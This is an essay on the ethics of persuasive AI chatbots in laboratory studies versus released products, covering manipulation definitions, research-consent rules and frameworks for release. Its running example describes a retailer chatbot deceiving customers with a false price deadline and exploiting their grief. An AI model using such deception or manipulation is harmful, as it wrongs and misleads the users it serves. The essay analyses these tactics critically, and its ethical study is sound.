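# The ethics of persuasive AI in laboratory studies and in released systems

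## What persuasive AI is and how studies of it are supervised

Persuasive AI is AI that people build, instruct or train to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Most persuasive AI systems are chatbots that run on a large language model, a program that learns to write replies from huge amounts of text. They coach people to exercise, argue for policies and sell products. To learn how well these systems work and what harm they can do, researchers sometimes instruct a chatbot to mislead or pressure people who have agreed to join a study. A company that did the same to its customers would wrong them. The main ethical questions are what separates the two cases, and how much researchers can learn from a study with protections about use without them.

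Research on persuasive AI began before today's chatbots. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired strangers online and told one of each pair to talk the other into giving part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The team collected 1,017 conversations and labelled the tactics in 300, including logical argument, stories meant to raise guilt or anger, and "foot-in-the-door" (asking for a small gift first and a larger one afterwards). Both persuader and target were human, but the team wanted to lay the groundwork for a machine that would fit its tactics to each listener's personality.

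Language models have since made such machines easy to build. These chatbots differ from a leaflet or an advertisement in ways that matter ethically. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and shift someone's view in small steps over a long series of conversations. Chatbots also hold far too many conversations for people to review them all.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

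*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which has open aims and uses relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is a separate form of influence that works by threat.

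Suppose a phone owner asks a retailer's chatbot about a paid backup plan. The chatbot persuades rationally if it discloses that the retailer profits from the plan, gives the price, describes the free alternatives and lets the owner compare them. It manipulates if it responds to the owner's mention of a dead parent by describing the loss of the last photographs again and again until the owner buys the plan out of dread, even if every sentence is true. It deceives if it says the price will double at midnight when the retailer plans no increase. It coerces if it threatens to lock the owner's existing files unless they pay.

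Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary between the two lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family has trouble with some clear cases. For example, a definition that requires covert influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hardly hidden. One that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, since a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs is not obviously manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and is not typically bad, because much of it smooths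 social life.

AI researchers have mostly settled for a working definition that separates rational persuasion from manipulation. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) uses this distinction. So do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, who stress that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The distinction is enough to classify clear cases, but in mixed cases, a finding that a chatbot "manipulated" people depends partly on which tactics the researchers chose to count as manipulation.

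### Process harm and outcome harm

Outcome harm is the damage that follows when a changed belief or action goes against the person's interests. Process harm is the wrong of attempting manipulation, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as an outcome harm with no process harm. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with an invented statistic commits a process harm, even though the smoker is better off.

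A failed attempt is harder to judge. If the phone owner doubts the midnight deadline, checks the retailer's website and closes the chat, they lose only a few minutes. Akbulut and colleagues would still record a process harm, because the reply was an attempt to get around the owner's judgement instead of informing it. Some philosophical definitions fit this view. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition identifies an attempt to manipulate by its means, such as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, and does not mention success.

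An attempt at manipulation wrongs an owner who sees through it, even though it does them no damage, much as a lie wrongs a listener who doesn't believe it. This is the better reply to someone who thinks that only effects matter and concludes that nothing bad happened. Their objection arises because process harm is usually described as harm to a person's autonomy, and this owner's autonomy stayed intact. There is also a practical reason to count attempts, which is that outcomes vary from person to person (advice to track calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight) and may take months to appear, whereas reviewers can find a manipulative reply in the transcript before anyone releases the system.

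Philosophers commonly hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that stronger reasons can outweigh this, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Another view, described as plausible in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that in some settings there is no objection to manipulation, as with misdirection in a game. A volunteer who has genuinely agreed that a chatbot may mislead them is in roughly the position of a card player. Much of research ethics consists of rules for making such agreement genuine.

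### The rules for research on people

In the United States, those rules rest on three principles that a national commission set out in 1979 in *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The commission had past abusive experiments in mind, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to keep observing the disease.

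Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the harms as much as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The commission therefore warned researchers against choosing groups because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate, which is clearly relevant to studies of manipulation.

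Informed consent puts respect for persons into practice. It is voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what its risks are. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a signed form is not enough if the participant did not understand it. These principles led to the Common Rule, a federal regulation whose current wording appears in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule also allows participants to quit at any time without penalty.

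Telling participants everything in advance would ruin many persuasion studies, because people who know which technique is coming will watch for it. The commission therefore allowed researchers to withhold some details, but only if the study truly needs the concealment, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and correcting any false beliefs the study created. Researchers may never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

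The Common Rule defines research as minimal risk when the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that the definition does not specify whose daily life sets the standard. For persuasion research, the standard could also change over time. People already encounter pushy advertising every day, and if manipulative chatbots become just as common, a study that uses one will look less risky by comparison.

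An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews a study before it starts. The Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. A covert experiment can be lawful because the board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.

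Under the rule, boards should weigh the risks of the study itself but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A board may therefore properly approve a safe experiment that shows how to build a more manipulative chatbot.

### From imagined scenarios to release

Studies of persuasive AI range from surveys about hypothetical chatbots to experiments on people who do not know they are being studied. Releasing a system means making it available outside a study to people who use it for their own purposes.

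| Setting | What happens | Who knows about the study | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined scenario | People read about a persuading machine and give their opinion | Everyone involved | The respondent, who can close the survey, and the researchers |
| Laboratory experiment | Recruited people do a set task, usually online, often with a working chatbot | Participants know, though perhaps not the real purpose | Participants, researchers and the ethics board |
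| Consented field experiment | People who have agreed meet the system during ordinary activity | Participants know, though they may forget about it day to day | Participants, researchers and the board, if someone notices a problem |
| Covert field experiment | Researchers randomly assign people to conditions during ordinary activity without telling them | The researchers, and a board if they consulted one | The researchers, the board and whoever runs the site |
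| Release | People use the system for their own ends | Often there is no study to know about | Users, who can leave, and the company, which can change or withdraw the system |

The settings lower in this table are more realistic, but researchers have less control over them. In a laboratory experiment, researchers choose the topic, limit the money at stake and can correct a false belief before the participant leaves. The results are hard to apply to ordinary life for the same reasons, since the participant knows that someone is watching, has little to lose and may never have cared about the topic. Researchers use the term external validity for the degree to which a study's result holds outside the study.

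A covert field experiment, such as the one on the discussion site Reddit in 2024 and 2025, recovers much of the realism lost in the laboratory. Its subjects can leave a conversation, but they cannot exercise their right to withdraw from the study because they do not know it exists. The Belmont commission offers little guidance on this problem, since it expressly declined to make policy on social experimentation and left the matter to a successor body.

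Once a persuasive AI system is released, its influence has real consequences, and research protections may not apply. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and it defines research as systematic work meant to produce general knowledge, which selling a chatbot is not. More realistic tests are therefore less safe, and the most realistic ones expose people who may not have agreed to take part.

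More realistic studies are not always more dangerous. A covert comparison of two polite charity emails is more realistic than a laboratory session in which a chatbot tries to persuade someone by using their fear of illness, and it is also less dangerous. Adding the laboratory's protections to a live system can also change the results. Wang and colleagues argued in 2019 that anyone who puts a persuasive agent into real conversations should disclose that it is a machine, give people a way to reach the humans behind it, get active consent for using their personal data and monitor the conversations continuously. These measures protect users, but disclosure may also change how users respond, so results from a test without it may not apply to a product that includes it.

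### How to read the size of an effect

When a persuasion study measures a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone signs a petition, researchers usually compare percentages. If 40% of people sign without talking to a chatbot and 46% sign after talking to one, the effect is 6 percentage points. This is also a 15% relative increase, because 6 is 15% of 40, and a headline with the 15% figure makes the effect sound much larger. Some papers give an odds ratio, which is the odds of signing in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the other group. Here it is about 1.28, where 1 would mean no effect.

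When the outcome is a position on a scale, the raw change is hard to compare between studies, because one may use a scale from 0 to 100 and another a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread:

effect = (average with the chatbot − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. A chatbot that raises the average rating by 5 points has an effect of 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. On a topic where people mostly agree and the standard deviation is only 10, the same 5-point rise is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which would move that person above about 69%.

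An average also doesn't show how the change was spread across participants. A 5-point rise could mean that everyone shifted by 5 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 50 and the rest did not move, and the second pattern should worry an ethics board far more. An effect of one percentage point, which is barely visible among 500 volunteers, amounts to 100,000 people in a released system with ten million users.

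The size of an effect depends on what it is compared with, so the comparison group matters as much as the number. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people being persuaded donated, against 42% of the persuaders. Because roles were assigned at random, the 12-point gap is a fair measure of the difference between the roles. It does not measure the effect of the conversation, since no group made the decision without one. The experiment also shows the risk of relying on what people say they will do, because 88 of those who agreed to donate during the chat then gave nothing.

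## Research safeguards and what becomes of them when a system is released

Suppose researchers want to know how many more people would buy the phone backup plan if the retailer's chatbot falsely said the price would rise at midnight. They could recruit adults, warn them that the chatbot may mislead them, give them play money and reveal the lie ten minutes later. The participants would agree to the risk and lose nothing of their own, and the researchers would publish the results. The retailer could instead test the same message in its shop, on customers who came for help with their phones. Those customers would spend their own money, nobody would tell them about the lie, and the retailer would keep the profit and not share the results.

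These protections are why a study may do things that a product may not. The argument applies only to studies that have them, and calling something a study doesn't create them. Medicine has detailed rules for deliberately exposing volunteers to something harmful, and some social scientists want to borrow them.

### Standards from medical challenge studies

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy. Its examples include surveys that present conspiracy theories and a study in which University of Minnesota researchers secretly sent flawed code to the Linux operating system project to test how its maintainers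 review contributions. A laboratory test of a manipulative chatbot also fits this definition.

Under the standards that Sen and colleagues adapt from medicine, researchers must show that their question matters and that no less risky method could answer it. A medical team might have to rule out animal tests and simulations. Social researchers nearly always have some alternative, such as archived conversations or simulated users, so Sen and colleagues ask whether the alternative would give knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism. In the deadline study, people could instead read a transcript and say whether they would have bought the plan. That would expose nobody to a live attempt at manipulation, but there is good reason to doubt the answers, since 88 people in Wang and colleagues' study promised the persuaders a donation and then gave nothing.

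This standard is too easy to meet on its own, so other standards have to limit the harm. A live experiment on unsuspecting people is usually more realistic than the alternatives, and a determined researcher could use that realism to justify almost anything.

Sen and colleagues ask for the lowest exposure that preserves the result, just as doctors give volunteers the smallest dose of a pathogen that can still answer the question. They think showing someone a mild false claim once might not be a major ethical issue, but repeated, emotionally charged lies would be unethical. The deadline study should therefore use one false deadline and not mention the owner's dead parent.

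Volunteers must also give informed consent and be free to leave without penalty. Their payment should reflect the time and risk involved without being so high that people who need the money ignore the danger. A manipulative chatbot might talk people out of leaving, so a careful researcher would put the exit button outside the chat and pay participants in full even if they press it.

Researchers watch for signs of harm while the study runs. They should also contact participants again later, but Sen and colleagues say this happens too rarely for anyone to understand the long-term effects. Researchers must also protect third parties, people outside the study whom a participant might affect. An ethics board, where one exists, reviews the whole plan before recruitment starts.

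Studies still need to meet the other standards when participants consent. If the deadline study had no comparison group, a thousand people could agree to join and be exposed to the deadline without anyone learning what it does. A board should refuse a study like that even if the risk is small.

### Whether a belief can be treated like an infection

Sen and colleagues distinguish social research from medicine. A clinic can identify its volunteers, screen them and isolate them if necessary, whereas research on a social media platform may reach anonymous people who never learn about it. A laboratory study of a chatbot avoids most of these problems because researchers recruit every participant, but it still differs from medicine in how well they can measure the dose, treat the effects and stop them from spreading.

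Researchers have no unit for measuring out persuasion as a medical laboratory measures out a dose of virus, and Sen and colleagues leave the relationship between dose and response to future research. Chatbots make the dose harder to control because they write new text for each participant, so researchers choose the instructions but don't know in advance what any one person will read. They can cap the number of replies and have a second program block dangerous ones, but two people in the same group may still receive quite different doses.

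Debriefing is the closest equivalent in persuasion research to giving antiviral drugs or oxygen to a medical volunteer who becomes seriously ill. It works best for plain falsehoods. If a chatbot falsely claimed that a price was about to rise, researchers can tell the participant so and show them the real price list. Debriefing is harder when the chatbot used true statements to stir up grief, because there is no false claim to withdraw. Researchers can explain the tactic, but the participant may still feel the grief. Debriefing also can't undo anything the participant has already done.

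Even a questionnaire can shift beliefs. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clifford and Sullivan (2023) asked members of a survey panel 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed them over several weeks. Conspiracy beliefs rose by 3% after the survey. The rise appeared mainly when the survey asked people to agree or disagree with a conspiratorial statement, and mostly disappeared when they could choose between the conspiracy and another explanation.

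The effect was small, and a change in wording removed most of it. But nobody in that survey argued for the conspiracies, whereas a persuasive chatbot would. The result also shows a weakness in the comparison with medicine. Testing a patient for a virus doesn't give them more of it, but a researcher has to ask about a false belief to find out whether it has gone, and a badly worded question may reinforce it.

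Doctors can isolate an infectious volunteer, but a participant in a persuasion study goes home and talks to people. Sen and colleagues suggest debriefing third parties as well as participants, which is possible only if the researchers can find them. Debriefing participants within minutes works better, since they have had little time to repeat what they heard. Leaving a false belief uncorrected for a month to see whether it lasts removes that protection. Researchers can reduce the problem by using only accurate claims in studies of lasting effects, but then they learn less about how long the effects of deception last.

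Medicine is therefore a better guide to what researchers owe volunteers before a study than to how fully they can repair any harm afterwards. If a study could leave volunteers with a belief that would be hard to correct or could lead to a dangerous decision, consent and a debriefing sheet are not enough, and the researchers should choose another topic.

### Which studies the US rules cover

American law applies some of these standards, but the Common Rule covers only research with federal involvement, including research abroad. Under HHS's text, interventions include manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, and interactions include communication between investigator and subject. A study in which university researchers have a chatbot persuade volunteers easily fits these definitions. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) shows that the rule was still in the federal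 code in June 2026.

Funding can decide whether the Common Rule applies to an experiment. A university team that tests the midnight deadline with a federal grant must follow the rule. The rule doesn't apply if the retailer tests the deadline on its customers with its own money, even if it assigns them at random and analyses the results just as carefully. Even a company that wanted general knowledge, and published it, would fall outside the rule if no federal agency funded or regulated the work. Other laws may still protect the customers, since the Common Rule leaves state, local and foreign protections in place.

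Covered researchers can ask a board to waive consent. Besides the conditions on minimal risk, practicability and participants' rights and welfare, Sen and colleagues list a fourth from the 2009 version of the rule, that participants receive further relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. The revised rule keeps all four and adds that studies using identifiable private information or biological samples must be impracticable without the identifying details.

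Persuasion researchers often have trouble showing that getting consent is impracticable, because they could usually ask for it. They have to argue that asking would spoil the result. The requirement that a study pose only minimal risk is a stronger barrier. A board should not accept a covert test of a chatbot that plays on people's bereavement, however much asking first would change their behaviour.

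Some studies that have participants' consent can skip full board review under an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* includes the regulation's examples, such as playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and deciding how to share a small amount of cash with someone. If the study deceives participants about its nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed beforehand to be deceived.

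HHS's advisory committee on research protections explains how to apply the exemption (HHS, 2017). Participants must be adults who can decide for themselves, and the intervention must be harmless, painless and brief, lasting a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Researchers may collect spoken or written answers and recordings but not, for example, heart readings from a sensor. They must also protect participants' privacy, which they can do by keeping the data anonymous.

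The committee's examples show the limits of the exemption. Researchers can give different tipping suggestions to restaurant customers who have agreed to a survey and know that some details will be revealed only at the end. A study in which students agree to use a simulated dating app does not qualify if the researchers plan for a fake date to reject them. The students know that the study involves deception, but both the rejection and the debriefing are likely to cause shame. Playing music every night for two weeks to consenting nursing home patients is harmless but does not qualify because it isn't brief.

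By these standards, a half-hour chat in which an AI argues for a tax policy would probably qualify for the exemption, but a chat that frightens people about their health probably would not. Nor would a friendly companion chatbot that volunteers use every evening for a month, even if every conversation is pleasant. Researchers can still run the longer study with a board's approval, but the exemption gives them a reason to prefer single sessions, even when the main concern is the effects of months of use.

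### What replaces each safeguard after release

A company that releases a persuasive AI system has substitutes for some research safeguards. Most of them are weaker.

| Safeguard | In a laboratory study | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Known participants | Researchers recruit each person and can contact them later | Accounts identify some users, but people share accounts or use the system without one |
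| Limited exposure | Researchers fix the topic and the number of replies | The company may set usage limits and filters, but users choose when to return and what to discuss |
| Screening | Researchers can exclude children and people in distress | The company may check ages or look for warning signs in conversations, and will miss some people |
| Debriefing | Participants learn what the researchers did and receive correct information | Usually nothing; a general notice that AI makes mistakes does not correct a particular claim |
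| Monitoring | Researchers read transcripts and ask participants about harm | The company can scan conversations and collect complaints, but rarely learns what users did next |
| Stopping rule | Researchers can decide in advance what result or injury will end the study | The company decides when to change or withdraw the system, unless a regulator or court steps in |
| Independent review | An ethics board can refuse permission | The company's own staff review the system, sometimes with outside testers |

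Terms of service are a poor substitute for recruiting people and asking for their consent. Sen and colleagues point out that using a platform is not meaningful consent to take part in research. It is even less like consent to being manipulated by a company. A volunteer who turns down the deadline study loses only a small payment, while the phone owner may have to accept the retailer's terms to get their phone working.

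Screening protects the people in a study but makes its results less informative about the system's effects after release. Medical challenge studies often choose healthy adults between 18 and 30 because they face less danger. Sen and colleagues ask who would count as a "healthy" participant online, but have no settled answer. A study that leaves out lonely, frightened or confused people can't show how the chatbot affects them, even though such people will use it once it is released.

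Released systems have no real substitute for debriefing. A retailer that used a false deadline to sell a product could in principle write to every buyer, admit that the deadline was false and offer a refund, but it would have little reason to use the deadline if it planned to do that. Debriefing is part of what makes deception acceptable in a study, so a company that won't correct a deception afterwards should not use it.

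After release, a company can monitor far more conversations than researchers can in a study, so it can spot rare problems that are unlikely to turn up among a few hundred volunteers. But it usually lacks a comparison group. If a customer chats with the bot and buys the product, the record doesn't show whether they would have bought it anyway. The company could find out by withholding the sales pitch from a random group of customers, but that would be an experiment on people who haven't agreed to one.

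A company can quickly switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Shutting down a chatbot may hurt people who have come to depend on it for companionship or advice.

An ethics board can refuse a study even when the researchers badly want to run it. A company's reviewers may be just as conscientious, but they work for the organisation that loses money if they block a release. Company safety frameworks and laws such as the European Union's AI Act add some outside checks, but they do not provide a board to review every release.

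### The same effect at two scales

Suppose, for illustration, that the false deadline raises the share of people who buy the backup plan by one percentage point. In a study where 1,000 people see the deadline, about 10 buy the plan because of it, and the researchers debrief everyone. If a released system with 100 million users shows the deadline to 1% of them, or 1 million people, about 10,000 buy the plan because of it, and nobody debriefs them.

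The researchers don't know which 10 people bought the plan because of the deadline, since many others would have bought it anyway. To correct those 10, they have to debrief all 1,000. The company would have the same problem with 1 million people, some of whom it can no longer reach.

Suppose 40% of people buy without seeing the deadline and 41% buy when they see it. A study with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss this effect, because chance alone could easily shift the measured difference by 4 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 38,000 people in each group. A safe, well-run study can therefore find no effect, and the company can still change thousands of purchases by releasing the same tactic.

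The calculation also assumes that the effect stays the same outside the laboratory, which is doubtful. Customers who are spending their own money may be harder to persuade than volunteers with play money, but they may be easier to persuade if the chatbot can use records of their past purchases and recent worries.

A short laboratory study leaves out some conditions of release, such as changes in how people use a system. Researchers can test a retailer's chatbot on backup plans, but customers may start asking it whether they can afford their phone bill, and the retailer may replace the underlying model a month later. The original result then no longer describes the system or its use.

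People often listen to friends because friends know them well and have earned their trust. A chatbot that someone talks to every day may gain some of the same advantages over time, and a half-hour session with an unfamiliar chatbot gives little idea of how much they matter. A questionnaire at the start of a study also can't reliably separate vulnerable people from everyone else. Sen and colleagues stress that vulnerability depends on circumstances and is not a fixed trait of certain groups. For example, a customer who would have passed a screening test in March may be grieving and unable to sleep in April.

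Commercial aims change what the system's owner looks for. Researchers who test a false deadline want to know whether it works and what harm it does. A retailer that tracks only sales could keep whichever wording sells most without anyone asking why it works. If that wording exploits fear, the company may manipulate customers without anyone there having intended to.

Finally, people who use a released system can influence one another. A study usually measures each participant separately and ends before this happens. If millions of people hear the same slanted argument from one chatbot, they may repeat it to friends who never used it, and people who agree may each take the other's agreement as independent support. Adding up individual effects from a laboratory would miss these effects, and could also overstate the change in a community where people argue back.

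### Early rules for designers

Designers wrote ethical rules for persuasive products long before modern chatbots. In 1999, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed judging persuasive technology by the motives behind it, the methods it uses and the outcomes its creators could reasonably predict. Their "golden" principle was that designers should attempt only persuasion they would accept themselves.

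They also ruled out misinformation, even for good causes. One of their examples is a bathroom scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to lower her risk of an eating disorder. If she finds out, she may stop trusting the scale and other devices like it. They thought this mattered more for machines than for salespeople because people expect some dishonesty from a salesperson but have no instinct for spotting it in a machine.

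The golden principle helps check hypocrisy, but it relies on the designer's imagination. A designer who has never had an eating disorder might accept daily pressure to count calories. Someone with extreme political views might welcome propaganda for them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander recognised that people can accept persuasion towards things others find objectionable, and they relied on their other principles to limit the harm.

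They wanted designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. They expected disclosure to weaken some techniques, but they argued this from everyday experience, such as people's distrust of car salespeople, and did not measure it.

That exception gives designers more freedom than researchers have. A researcher who conceals a technique ordinarily needs an ethics board's approval, whereas a designer can decide alone, and the guidelines require no debriefing. A technique that stops working once people know about it also gives reason to suspect manipulation, since good evidence should still persuade people who scrutinize it. This is not proof, because even a harmless reminder might become less effective when someone explains the psychology behind it.

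Wang and colleagues were stricter in 2019. They said users should know that they are talking to a machine, and made no exception for cases where knowing this makes persuasion harder. They also said that developers should choose an aim that benefits the people being persuaded before building a system's persuasive abilities. Their own charity task doesn't quite meet that standard, because the donations helped children and came out of the donors' pay. A strict reading of the standard would rule out many charity appeals, while a looser one would let a company claim that almost any sale benefits somebody.

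Both sets of guidelines depend on designers choosing to follow them. Neither gives users or an outside body the power to stop a release.

### Treating release as an experiment on society

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) argues that releasing a new technology is already an experiment on society, because nobody can foresee all its effects. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. A persuasive chatbot that remembers years of conversations would fit that definition, whereas a new bridge of a familiar design would not.

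Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and institutions may depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Better forecasting helps, but some surprises will remain. Van de Poel therefore recommends introducing technology gradually, monitoring its effects and correcting mistakes while that is still possible.

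He does not think that individual informed consent can govern this process. Some risks fall on whole communities. A phone owner could agree to talk to a political chatbot, for example, but the election result would also affect their neighbours. Requiring consent from everyone affected would let any one person veto something that might benefit many others. People also can't give informed consent to risks that nobody has identified.

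In an engineering ethics textbook, Martin and Schinzinger suggested replacing individual consent with a system in which the public receives the relevant information and a representative group consents on its behalf. Van de Poel objects that if the group must agree unanimously, any one member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still informed consent. He instead derives 16 conditions from four broad principles of medical ethics.

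| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. Try other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks while protecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more. 6. Stay flexible and avoid locking society into the technology. 7. Do not undermine society's resilience. |
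| Do good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect autonomy | 10. Inform the people affected. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let those affected influence how the experiment starts, runs and ends. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Be just | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Reverse any harm, or compensate people if that is impossible. |

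Van de Poel regards each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also lets a company decide that its own reasons are strong enough to override a condition. Conditions 9 and 11 are therefore especially important, because they require someone to answer for the decision and someone outside the company to approve it.

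The retailer's chatbot fails condition 10 because it doesn't tell customers that its deadline is false, and it is hard to name a social benefit that would satisfy condition 8. Laboratory tests might satisfy condition 1, and the retailer could satisfy condition 5 by starting with a few customers. Customers can leave the chat, as condition 13 requires, but they have less reason to leave if they don't know the chatbot is deceiving them.

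The framework is most useful for outcome harms that nobody can predict, such as the effects of a chatbot that gives honest advice to the same person for ten years. It is less useful for process harms, because a company can know without an experiment that lying to customers wrongs them. The company therefore can't defend the false deadline by saying that the effects are uncertain and that it will monitor them.

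Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that release is an experiment in the scientific sense. Scientists can set up what they want to study, control the conditions and observe the result from outside. They may do this imperfectly, but they know what counts as an intervention. Kroes argues that with a large system of machines, people, companies and laws, nobody is outside the system to act as the experimenter.

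In the retailer's chatbot example, the retailer sets the instructions but also reacts to its competitors and depends on the sales. Staff may ignore company rules, while customers find uses that nobody planned and post advice on getting discounts from the bot. People may disagree about whether the system is the chatbot alone or also includes the shop, the payment company and consumer law. Some effects may emerge only when all these parts act together, so controlling each part would not be enough to control the whole.

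Being able to stop an experiment also protects people less than it seems to. Kroes gives the example of engineers who load a beam until it buckles. They can remove the load, but the beam stays bent. Similarly, a company that withdraws a chatbot doesn't restore the beliefs or friendships its users had before. Experiments can also get out of control, as the test that led to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster did.

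Kroes considers a looser kind of experiment, in which people keep redesigning a technology as they learn from its use. He doubts that this counts as an experiment, because each redesign changes the thing under study and it becomes unclear what anyone has learned and what it applies to. The philosopher Schiaffonati accepts a broader use of the term. She proposes "explorative" experiments for computing, in which people exercise control after a technology has entered its social setting instead of fixing all the conditions in advance.

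Van de Poel accepts much of what Kroes says. He agrees that a social experiment has no clearly separate scientific experimenter and that society learns from it by trial and error, and he has given up individual informed consent as the main test. Kroes urges caution about transferring rules such as informed consent from science to technology. His objection is stronger against the conditions that assume someone can stop the experiment and reverse its harms. A company has more control over a chatbot on its own computers than anyone has over a national power grid, but that control covers only the software, not what people have already come to believe.

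Whether a release counts as an experiment matters less than what a company might use that label to justify. Researchers may deceive volunteers because the volunteers have consented to take part, their exposure is limited, they are debriefed, and outsiders review the study. A company that calls its release an experiment takes on duties to monitor and correct it, but does not gain the researchers' permission to deceive.

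A gradual release is still worthwhile. The retailer could offer an honest version of its chatbot to 1,000 customers, check for complaints and refund requests, and expand to 10,000 only if it finds no serious problem. Kroes's point about redesign applies here too. If the retailer rewrites the chatbot's instructions between the two stages, it can infer much less from the first 1,000 customers about what will happen to the next 10,000, so it should return to the smaller group before expanding.

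## Surveys of what people accept from a persuading machine

The safest way to study unethical persuasion is to describe it and ask people what they think of it, because researchers don't have to deceive or frighten anyone. Surveys also improve on the golden principle for designers, which relies on what one designer would accept.

### Four ways to urge someone to act

Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and saving them would mean another person's death. Philosophers usually ask whether someone may make that sacrifice. Guerini and colleagues asked whether a third party may persuade someone to make it, and by what means.

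They used three versions of the problem. In the bystander version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, a man called Alex can push a very large man off a bridge, and the man's body will stop the trolley. The catastrophe version is similar, but the train is carrying a deadly virus towards a bomb, and the explosion would cause an epidemic that kills half the world's population.

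In each version, a voice urges the person to act. Participants read either that the voice belonged to a human stationmaster or that it came from an intelligent surveillance system. The footbridge messages were as follows:

- **Argument:** Push the man. The trolley will kill him, but hitting him will bring it to a halt in time to save the other five.
- **Positive emotion:** The same argument, plus a promise that Alex will become a hero.
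- **Negative emotion:** The same argument, plus a warning that if Alex does nothing, "you will feel the guilt for the rest of your life".
- **Lie:** Push the man. His weight will set off an electronic system that stops the trolley, and he cannot die from this height.

The participants were 124 psychology students at a university in northern Italy, about three-quarters of them women. Each student judged all 12 combinations of scenario and message, answering yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use that message. The students knew the real facts, so they could tell which message was false.

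| Message | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60% | 43% | 65% | 57% |
| Lie | 62% | 40% | 61% | 55% |
| Positive emotion | 44% | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Negative emotion | 23% | 22% | 29% | 24% |
| All messages | 47% | 35% | 46% | 43% |

In the experiment by Guerini and colleagues, acceptance was 40% in one group and 45% in the other, so the gap between the human and the machine could be due to chance. But each group had only about 62 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

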